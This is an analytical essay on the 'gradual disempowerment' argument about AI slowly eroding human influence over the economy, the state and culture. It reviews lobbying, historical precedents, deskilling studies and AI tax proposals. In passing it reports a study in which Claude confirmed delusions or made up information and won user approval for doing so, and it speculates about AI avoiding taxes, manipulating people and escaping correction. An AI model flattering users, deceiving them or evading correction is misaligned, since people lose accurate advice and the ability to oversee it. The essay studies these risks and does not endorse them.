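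Jedlička thinks AI may change this, because it threatens highly skilled professionals who may be better able to organize than earlier victims of automation. Staff at AI companies already have some influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to an industry campaign group after what NDTV Profit describes as massive pushback from employees. OpenAI needs those employees, though it is also trying to automate their research.

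Laws can protect workers who have no union. In September 2026, California banned employers from firing people solely on the decision of an AI system. This keeps a person involved in the decision, and employers can't avoid the law by running the AI in another state. But the law doesn't stop them from replacing workers with AI.

Some pressure for restraint also comes from inside the industry. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Slower progress would give everyone more time, but firms could keep replacing people with the AI they already have.

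### Lobbying and the limits of an election

In the 2026 elections, groups on both sides of the debate spent heavily. Leading the Future, whose donors include Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million to support light regulation. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent over $63 million. About half its donations came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), so it isn't a grassroots movement either.

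Money did not reliably decide the outcome. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 of them won, but many had safe seats. The group also helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, although Public First spent almost twice as much to support him. The industry lost nearly every vote on data centres despite its budget.

Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against the industry, won majorities in the election of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives.

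NDTV Profit points out that it is much easier to stop a federal law than to pass one. This helps explain why the backlash has done better against data centres than against delegating work to AI. Opponents can stop a data centre just by getting a town to refuse permission, but a company usually needs no permission to give an accountant's work to an AI. To prevent that, opponents have to get a new rule passed, and the industry only has to block it.

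The industry and the Trump administration have also tried to weaken rules that states had already passed. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The state apparently did so because it feared losing. But Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and Democrats are now rewriting the leading bill so that stronger state rules would survive. In November, governors of both parties asked Congress to preserve their powers (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

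Governments can also respond with agreements that demand little of companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors that has no legal force. Even if the companies kept every promise, those controls would not require their customers to keep employing people.

### Luddites, reactors and modified crops

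Earlier campaigns against technology had very different results:

| Campaign | What opponents could block | Result at home | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites in England, 1811–1816 | Individual machines, by breaking them | The government crushed the movement and mechanization continued | Other countries copied British machinery |
| Nuclear power from the 1970s | Sites, permits and evacuation plans | Austria never opened its finished plant; Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 | France kept most of its reactors and China built dozens |
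| Genetically modified crops in Europe from the 1990s | Official approvals and supermarket sales | Farmers grow very few, mostly in Spain | Farmers in the Americas grow them widely |

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machinery that employers used to cut wages or replace skilled labour. They couldn't vote, and unions were illegal. The government sent thousands of troops, made machine-breaking punishable by death, and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Farm workers who smashed threshing machines in 1830 also faced hanging or transportation to Australia, but they had more success. Many farmers in southern England went without the machines for years, partly because labour was so cheap that the machines saved them little.

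Opponents of nuclear power could vote and go to court, and a reactor can't open without the cooperation of many public bodies. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting a plant that was ready to run. On Long Island, New York, the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant. Its owner agreed in 1989 to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion and had never sold electricity commercially. But the protesters were opposing an industry that was already in trouble. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

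The campaign against genetically modified crops succeeded because shoppers saw little benefit in them and could easily buy something else. Supermarkets competed to remove them from their shelves, and the European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. In 2006 the United States, Canada and Argentina won a trade case over the delays, but European farmers still planted very few modified crops. However, Europe's livestock eat large amounts of soya grown elsewhere, most of it genetically modified.

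A town can refuse a data centre, as it can a reactor, but it cannot as easily refuse the use of AI, which is more like imported genetically modified soya. AI may also be harder to give up than nuclear power or genetically modified crops, because its benefits to users are more obvious and it gives more of an advantage to rivals who keep using it. Austria could buy electricity from its neighbours, and European farmers could plant ordinary maize, but an army that refused AI might lose a war to one that used it.

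Rules about where AI may run are easier to avoid than rules about what people may use it for. If Ohio required a person to decide every insurance claim from an Ohio resident, an insurer couldn't avoid the rule by using a data centre in Malaysia. It might still leave the Ohio market, though. Similarly, if Ohio limited the use of AI in its factories, foreign manufacturers that used more AI could undersell them. Limits on use work best where the service has to be provided locally, as in a port or a hospital, or where the country is too large a market for companies to abandon.

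### Whether protest would keep its force

Proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that protest depends on the same leverage that AI erodes. Dockworkers can close a port and OpenAI's staff can embarrass its president only while their work is needed. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to strengthen the security forces. Jedlička objects that they assume, without examining the conflict, that this would hold off a revolution.

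Surveillance could make it harder for people to organize. The Luddites met at night and relied on neighbours not to inform on them, which would be much harder if AI could monitor everyone's messages and movements. AI could also talk people out of protesting, since it can already out-argue debate champions. So far, though, the industry has failed to persuade towns to accept data centres, despite having far more money than its opponents.

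Jedlička's idea of a social singularity suggests a reply to the point about leverage, though he does not address that point directly. If people act because they expect AI to replace them, they can act while employers still need their labour and governments still need their votes. He also lists surveillance among the grievances that could swell a protest movement, so suppressing opposition might provoke more of it. But he concedes that people could still permanently lose control over AI, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might learn to predict and steer social upheavals.

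The vote on data centres supports his argument about timing, because Americans mobilized while most of them still had jobs. It offers less support for his argument about their aims. The campaign group Conserve Ohio hopes to put a constitutional amendment before voters in 2027 that would ban data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts, but an Ohio employer could obey the ban and still replace its staff with AI running in another state.

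## Whether gradual change leaves time to correct mistakes

Voters who ban data centres when they really want to protect their jobs can try a different law after the next election. A slow process seems to allow many such attempts, which is why Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. The process is slow, so people can study it as it happens and will come to understand it much better than they do now.
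2. The more people lose, the more reason they have to fix the problem. If everyone were about to lose everything, everyone would want to stop it.
3. People could use powerful AI to help, because the AI systems in this scenario serve people imperfectly but don't sabotage them.
4. People will therefore respond much more effectively later than they could today.

He contrasts this with an AI takeover or a coup, where powerful AI systems or people would resist any correction. The contrast is a sensible way for a researcher with limited time to choose between problems. But the second step shows that people would want to correct the mistake without showing that they could. For example, a worker replaced by AI has more reason to strike but less power to do so.

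### What a correction needs

Suppose Hammer Co. lets an AI system do its purchasing and later wants people to take the work back. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, and enough people have to agree that it is bad. The company also needs people who know how to do the work and someone with the authority to order the change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives a similar list for technology in general: knowledge of the risk, technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support.

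Hammer Co. could lose any of these through a ratchet or a shifting baseline. A ratchet is a change that is easy to make and hard or impossible to reverse. With a shifting baseline, people judge the present against the recent past and so don't notice a long decline. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal.

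| What correction needs | How Hammer Co. could lose it |
|---|---|
| A visible sign | Managers overrule the AI a little less often each year, and each new manager thinks the current rate is normal (shifting baseline) |
| Agreement that it is bad | Few employees remember choosing suppliers themselves, so they don't miss it (shifting baseline) |
| The skill to take over | A buyer can leave in a month, but a new one takes years to train (ratchet) |
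| Authority to act | The company has signed long contracts that only its AI can carry out (ratchet) |

Suppose managers overrule 20% of the AI's choices at first, and this rate falls by a tenth each year. A manager who stays for four years sees it fall by about a third. After five such managers, or 20 years, it is down to 2.4%, although none of them saw a dramatic change. The rate may have fallen because the AI improved, so the company would also need to know whether its managers could still spot a bad choice.

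### The Collingridge dilemma

Davidson's first step is half of a well-known problem in technology policy. In 1980, the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a profession delegates its work to AI and then loses 10% of its trained people each year. After ten years, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) remain. Meanwhile, people's understanding of the problem starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points each year. Suppose also that the chance of a successful correction is their understanding multiplied by the share of trained people left.

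| Years after delegation | Understanding | Trained people left | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 59% | 35% |
| 8 | 90% | 43% | 39% |
| 10 | 100% | 35% | 35% |
| 20 | 100% | 12% | 12% |

Davidson is right that acting immediately would be a mistake here, because the best time to act is after eight or nine years. But if nobody began to study the problem until the fifth year, the best chance of success would fall from 39% to 23%. Postponing the research helps only if people learn much faster later. If they learned three times as fast from the fifth year, perhaps with AI's help, their best chance would be 43%. His advice therefore depends on whether faster learning outweighs the declining capacity to act.

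Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging deeply with the rest of his work. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they could easily change if they turned out to be a mistake, rather than concluding that control was hopeless. On this advice, a company could delegate its purchasing to AI but keep a few employees practised in buying.

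### Noticing the loss

Few organizations measure how much their people still decide. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure this with the mathematics of group decision-making. It calls a group a decisive coalition if its members can settle a matter by agreeing. The coalition is minimal if removing any one member would take away that power.

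In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a matter, and there are ten ways to choose three. If AI systems replace two of five human members, only one of those ten groups is entirely human, but every group still includes at least one person. Although a third replacement also removes just one person, it lets the AI systems decide everything without human consent, and the two remaining people can't win a vote without the support of at least one AI system.

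Moon and Boudreaux want organizations to track the number, size and membership of such coalitions over time. At the end point of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit this description, so it matters who the members are. Tracking members would still miss an AI that chose which proposals reached an all-human committee, so they recommend testing separately whether AI shapes the options people see.

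In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs, such as how often people override an AI, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He also says people might be unable to reverse the loss because AI systems that held power would have to choose to return it, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from so many organizations would be complicated and expensive. The model defines what to measure but doesn't show how far the loss has gone. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that could measure this loss each time a new AI model comes out.

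### Whether people would heed a warning

Some skeptics argue that people won't have to notice the danger on their own, because their AI systems will warn them. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one skeptic expected leaders to ask AI what would happen if they ran an organization in a particular way, and to choose another way if a trustworthy AI predicted that everyone would end up powerless. Shareholders and directors would not need to cooperate with rivals, he argued, since each would vote to keep their own power. He accepted that some people might use AI to deceive others, but he doubted that powerful people would wait to ask for advice until their own organizations had already deluded them.

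Proponents replied that people can hear a warning and still be unable to act on it. One imagined two competing teams of people and AI. Team A's people tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's people ask for the same thing, but only if they are sure to remain in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will be team A, whose people are no longer in charge. The skeptic asked why both teams couldn't survive. The answer matters because a company can heed a warning if that means losing 2% of its sales, but not if it means going bankrupt.

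AI might also be bad at warning people that they are gradually losing influence. Developers can easily train it on tasks where they soon learn whether it was right, such as fixing software, but they would have to wait thirty years to check a forecast of how much influence voters will have by then. An AI could therefore outperform people at most paid work and still miss a slow decline in voters' influence.

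*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence on whether people want an adviser who contradicts them. Its four authors include two from Anthropic and two of Kulveit's co-authors on the original paper. They used Claude to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to delegate personal decisions. In more than 95% of test cases, Claude's rating was within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

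Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would still have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

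The researchers also studied conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common during that time. The researchers can't say why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train AI to earn approval, they may produce advisers that agree with people when they should warn them.

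The study provides little evidence about directors or ministers, who have more reason than most users to want the truth. It also could not follow users after a conversation ended, so it missed anyone who regretted the advice but never told Claude. A long-term loss of judgment would be even harder to detect this way, because a user whose judgment had declined might not regret the advice.

### Keeping the skill to take over

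People don't need every skill that machines replace. *Who's in Charge?* points out that a traveller who uses satellite navigation loses nothing important by forgetting how to steer by the stars. She would need the old skill only if the satellites failed or she stopped trusting them. People may likewise need their old skills to correct a mistake with AI.

The best-known evidence comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

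The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The true fall in the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study can't establish that AI caused the decline. Patients in the two periods differed. The proportion of women, for example, fell from 62% to 55%. The researchers adjusted for some of the differences, but others may have remained. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season may have affected the results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against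 blaming AI alone.

A later trial was more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
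|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last stages. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last stage, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

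Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A loss of skill might therefore be real but fade once doctors stop using AI, which would support Davidson. However, all these doctors had learned to do the examination without AI, so neither study shows what would happen to doctors who had always used it.

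A profession that has stopped training people is harder to rebuild than one whose members are out of practice. Suppose it began with 1,000 experts and has 349 left after ten years. If each can train one newcomer at a time and training takes six years, the profession will have 698 experts six years after training resumes and will pass 1,000 only after a second round, at twelve years. If it had noticed the harm after five years, it would have had 590 experts left and needed only one round. Good AI tutors might shorten the training, though a profession that no longer trusted its AI might not want to rely on them.

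Better AI could make a loss of shared knowledge more likely, according to a model described by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative. In the model, when people learn for themselves, they also add to what everyone knows. Moderately accurate AI can leave society better off on balance, but very accurate AI gives people so little reason to learn that the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. There can also be a tipping point, which would make the loss hard to reverse.

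### Governments that only have time for crises

Governments can similarly lose the capacity to deal with slow problems. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments already favour visible crises over invisible risks, and that AI could make this worse. AI systems that compete for attention would amplify whatever was most dramatic. Each crisis would then take money and analysts away from long-term work, until the people able to do that work left. Officials would hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looked slow, and would lose the ability to question those decisions. AI systems might also keep applying the values of the year people built them.

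In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Combining ways to contest AI decisions with a guaranteed minimum of attention for serious problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but doesn't prevent it. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose and are not forecasts based on real governments.

Some institutions also resist the pressure of daily events better than the argument implies. Central banks and statistical offices, for example, continue long-term work during most crises because the law protects their independence. Sahoo similarly proposes constitutionally protecting budgets for prevention and reserving some decisions for people. These measures would be deliberately inefficient, to keep people in practice. A government would have to adopt them while it still could, and before any crisis had shown that they were necessary.

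### Ozone and leaded petrol

People have corrected slow and nearly invisible harms before. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, and rich countries had ended nearly all production of CFCs by 1996. The ozone layer is recovering, although recovery over Antarctica may take until the 2060s.

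Leaded petrol took much longer to correct. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the next year five workers died after making the additive at a New Jersey refinery. Sales continued, partly because the industry's leading scientist argued that the lead found in ordinary people was natural and harmless. By then almost everyone had absorbed lead from industry, so the baseline had shifted. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

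Both corrections depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. Scientists could measure ozone in the air and lead in the blood, and agree on what had caused the change. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, and a fund helped poorer countries switch. American carmakers also wanted unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they needed to meet new pollution limits. A country could give up either product without falling far behind its rivals. Officials could investigate the harm and write the rules without CFCs or leaded petrol, but a government that had delegated its work to AI might need AI for both.

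The ozone case also shows that at least one task, keeping records for later comparison, has to start early. The British scientists recognized the loss because their Antarctic station had kept records since the 1950s. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations regularly test whether they could return decisions to people. A hospital could do this by having its doctors work without AI one day a month and recording the results, but it would need to start while most of them still remembered how to work that way.

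## Whether the safeguards would fail together

Skeptics can accept that every safeguard has weaknesses and still expect people to keep their influence, because several safeguards protect it. If hospitals let their doctors get out of practice, for example, a regulator could order them to keep the doctors' skills up. If the regulator did nothing, voters could elect a government that would replace the regulator. Engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends it for managing risks from AI, because when one independent layer fails, the others still work. Kulveit doubts that the layers protecting human influence are independent.

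### The shell game

Kulveit compares many of his conversations about gradual disempowerment to a shell game, in which a swindler shuffles three shells so that the pea hidden under one of them is never where the player looks. When he argued that automation could take away people's economic power, the people he was talking to answered that the state would redistribute the money. When he explained why the state might become less responsive, they said that democratic institutions and cultural values would prevent it. When he turned to culture, they looked to the economy or the government for a solution.

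He considers each of these answers reasonable, but he objects that all three systems would come to depend less on people at the same time. He thinks specialists in any one system are especially likely to miss this.

Some skeptical arguments rely on one system to correct another. Smith, an economist, expects most governments to step in before markets let people starve. Davidson expects consumers with money to keep culture in check, and suggests a tax if AI systems start earning the money instead. Such reliance can be reasonable, since redistribution is a job for governments. It is a mistake only if the same problem would also weaken the other system, and Kulveit has to show that it would.

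### How trouble could spread

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why the economy, the state and culture might not keep one another in line:

- *Influence between them can do harm as well as good.* Governments can restrain an industry, but an industry can also use its money to change laws and attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades.
- *Relying on one system puts more strain on it.* If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on the state more, and it gains leverage over them.
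- *Similar incentives act on all of them.* Companies adopt AI for profit, governments to keep up with rivals, and individuals because they find it useful or good company. Nobody has to plan the result.

Davidson took the paper to mean that disempowerment would start with the economy, and reasoned that if people kept their income, they would also keep their influence over culture and the state. A commenter who had worked on the paper replied that the most worrying route starts with ideas. People might come to believe, while they were still rich, that they should hand power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that economic competition could spread such a belief, but he thought "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI" described the danger better than an interplay between the economy, culture and the state.

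Sahoo also starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. In Sahoo's account, distorted values lead to bad politics, then to bad regulation, and then to faster adoption of AI, which distorts values further. Sahoo argues that social media algorithms have already shown how this process begins. This is weaker evidence than Sahoo suggests, because researchers still dispute how much harm social media has done.

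### Taxing AI and paying out the money

The argument over taxes shows how relying on one system can put more strain on it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson says that if AI systems earned substantial wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. At that rate, people would receive over half of all income even if AI systems earned all of it. But people would depend more on the payments as AI systems earned a larger share of income. The table shows this growing dependence for a tax of exactly 50%.

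| AI systems' share of income before tax | People's share after tax | Part of people's income that comes from the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 11% |
| 60% | 70% | 43% |
| 90% | 55% | 82% |
| 99% | 50.5% | 98% |

Kulveit objects that taxation makes the state "a more load-bearing component of the system", and he expects the state to need its citizens less by then. Davidson asked why depending on property rights would be anything new. The same question applies to taxes, and so does the same answer, that people can now fall back on their wages. Davidson also pointed out that many people would own capital and wouldn't need the payments.

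A government would also have more to gain by cutting off people's income if that income came from a tax on AI, because it would keep the money it stopped paying out. If it stopped people from working today, it would lose the tax on their wages and whatever they produced.

AI systems might also avoid the tax by passing off their own consumption as investment. One commenter on Davidson's essay thought the tax would be about as hard to collect as taxes on corporations. Davidson agreed that AI systems could avoid it this way, but he still thought taxation was a good way to deal with any wages they received.

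### Passing the tax early

One remedy is to pass the tax while governments still need their citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, want governments to act "preemptively before governments lose all incentives to do so". They propose a percentage tax on what AI companies bill customers for tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write. The money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so countries without AI companies would benefit, and companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their data centres.

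Companies might under-report their tokens, so the cloud provider that runs the model would check the count from outside. If that failed, the company would pay a standard rate based on average use, an idea borrowed from Norway. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generated its output. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two reliably. A company could also avoid the cloud provider by running an open model on its own computers.

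They also use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly the tax discourages taxable work. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when labour earns 60% of income, but only about 1% when labour earns 1%. In the second case, a government would need to tax something else even if it cared nothing for its citizens. An early law may therefore matter less for collecting the money than for making sure that people receive it.

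The token tax would do little to slow the replacement of workers, because Irwin and colleagues would apply it only to final consumption. Hammer Co. would pay no tax on the AI that did its purchasing. Irwin and colleagues also suggest phasing the tax in only once AI profits reach "transformative levels". A legislature could set that threshold in advance, but a later one could raise it.

A bill in the US House of Representatives has a trigger of this kind. It would raise taxes on large AI companies if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The companies would start by owing 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was more. These rates are far below Davidson's 50%. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% levy on OpenAI, Anthropic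 and xAI, which would give Americans shares in the companies.

According to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, President Trump also seems drawn to public stakes in AI companies. The article compares such plans with Norway's oil fund, which holds more than $390,000 per citizen.

A country that taxes AI tokens alone may struggle. A report by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, favours an international token tax, according to The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026). If Britain acted by itself, its firms would pay a tax that foreign rivals avoided, and American and Chinese AI companies would have to accept continuous audits for Britain's benefit. Irwin and colleagues suggest that willing countries act together, since the United States has threatened tariffs over similar taxes on digital services. Governments could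 also tax data centres, chips, data or automation, which are among the options in Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). He argues that taxes can "check power" as well as raise money, but a government has to be willing to use them that way.

### What the safeguards have in common

The next table lists what each of the skeptics' safeguards rests on, and whether that includes people's leverage.

| Safeguard | What it rests on | Rests on leverage? |
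|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage | A limit on compute that doesn't also limit people | Only if governments have to impose the limit |
| New work | Tasks that people do better or more cheaply than AI | No |
| Demand for human company | Lasting tastes, and few machine-made goods that people like better | No |
| Ownership of capital | Courts and officials who enforce owners' claims | Yes |
| Taxes on AI | A government that keeps paying out the money | Yes |
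| Laws on AI ownership and delegation | Legislatures that keep the laws, and officials who enforce them | Yes |
| Slow adoption | Unreliable AI, and firms that take years to reorganize | No |
| Institutional adaptation | Governments that need workers, soldiers or votes | Yes |
| Public resistance | Strikes, votes and refused permits | Yes |
| Time to correct mistakes | People with the skill and authority to step in | Partly |

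Five of these ten safeguards depend on people's leverage over employers and governments, so all five would weaken if those institutions could do without people. Cheap, reliable AI that could do nearly any job would also undermine new work and slow adoption, which don't depend on leverage.

Suppose people have five safeguards, each with a 30% chance of failing. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning, not to estimate the real risk. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A common cause of failure could make that chance much higher.

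Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a common cause, such as AI that can replace almost everyone. If it occurs, each safeguard fails 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, each fails 15% of the time. Each safeguard still has a 30% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all five fail is now

0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.15⁵ ≈ 12%

which is about fifty times as high. The result depends heavily on how much damage the common cause does. If each safeguard failed 50% of the time when it occurred and 25% otherwise, the chance that all five failed would be only 0.7%.

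Adding a sixth safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce the 12% to about 11%. An unrelated safeguard with a 30% chance of failing would reduce it to 3.5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a similar point about AI safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time but always fail together, they offer no more protection than one.

### Whether the systems could correct one another

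Davidson asks why the economy, the state and culture wouldn't keep one another in good condition, given that they start that way. Jedlička's complaint about one-sided feedback is similar. If influence between the systems can do good as well as harm, workers who lose their jobs might, for example, elect a government that taxes AI. Davidson doesn't claim this is guaranteed, and the commenter who had worked on the paper said only that things could "easily go the opposite way".

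Losses of human influence can reinforce each other without ending in collapse. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each loss causes another half as large in a different system. The total loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 points. If each change instead provokes an opposite one half as large, the total is 10 − 5 + 2.5 − …, or about 6.7 points. The total loss grows without limit only if each loss causes another at least as large.

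Proponents therefore need to show that harmful feedback between the systems would be strong, or that something else would push all three in the same direction. The incentives that Kulveit and his co-authors describe could provide that push, because competition could reduce human influence in each system even if the systems barely affected one another.

Skeptics can also reply that one working safeguard may be enough. In the example with a 12% chance of total failure, there is an 88% chance that at least one safeguard works. Whether one is enough depends on which one it is. If elections still worked, voters could tax AI, limit compute or restore lost rights. If only the demand for human company survived, people might have well-paid jobs but no way to repair the other safeguards.

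### Whether the argument can be tested

Kulveit can answer each objection by pointing to another system that might fail, so a skeptic may wonder whether anything could prove him wrong. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint about a different argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case for a rapid AI catastrophe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Mechanize, the book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute.

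A commenter on Davidson's essay reported hearing gradual disempowerment described as "indefinite pessimism", because it is vague about what form the trouble will take. A defender of the argument compared it to predicting that a chess master will beat you without being able to say how. But that prediction relies on chess masters' long record of beating beginners, and there is no such record for societies that stopped needing human labour.

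Kulveit and colleagues propose things to measure, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. Their claim about mutual reinforcement would look weaker if governments responded to heavy automation by taxing AI more and protecting citizens better, and stronger if those protections declined along with human work. For this to be a fair test, proponents would have to accept in advance that higher AI taxes and better protections would count against their claim.

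Kulveit has also suggested that discomfort explains some of the resistance to his argument. He describes a "flinch", in which intelligent people turn to more familiar risks, and says that researchers at AI companies have institutional reasons not to engage deeply.

Several readers on LessWrong disagreed with Kulveit. One told him that most people think he is wrong after hearing a short summary. This reader had stopped after the executive summary, partly because they expected power to be more concentrated and AI to advance faster than in Kulveit's scenario. Another argued that most research of this type is bad and takes a lot of effort to evaluate, so people reasonably dismiss it quickly. Kulveit replied that the paper's introduction takes no more than ten minutes to read. The critic had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and hadn't found it easy.

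These readers had reasons unrelated to discomfort for rejecting or ignoring the argument. But the first reader's reasons are not very reassuring, since concentrated power and faster AI are dangers too. A third reader asked for detailed examples, so that when someone says the state will handle the problem, proponents of the argument can describe what the state might look like in five years. If the proposed solution is a tax on AI, they could start by describing who would have the power to stop the payments and what would happen to a government that stopped them.
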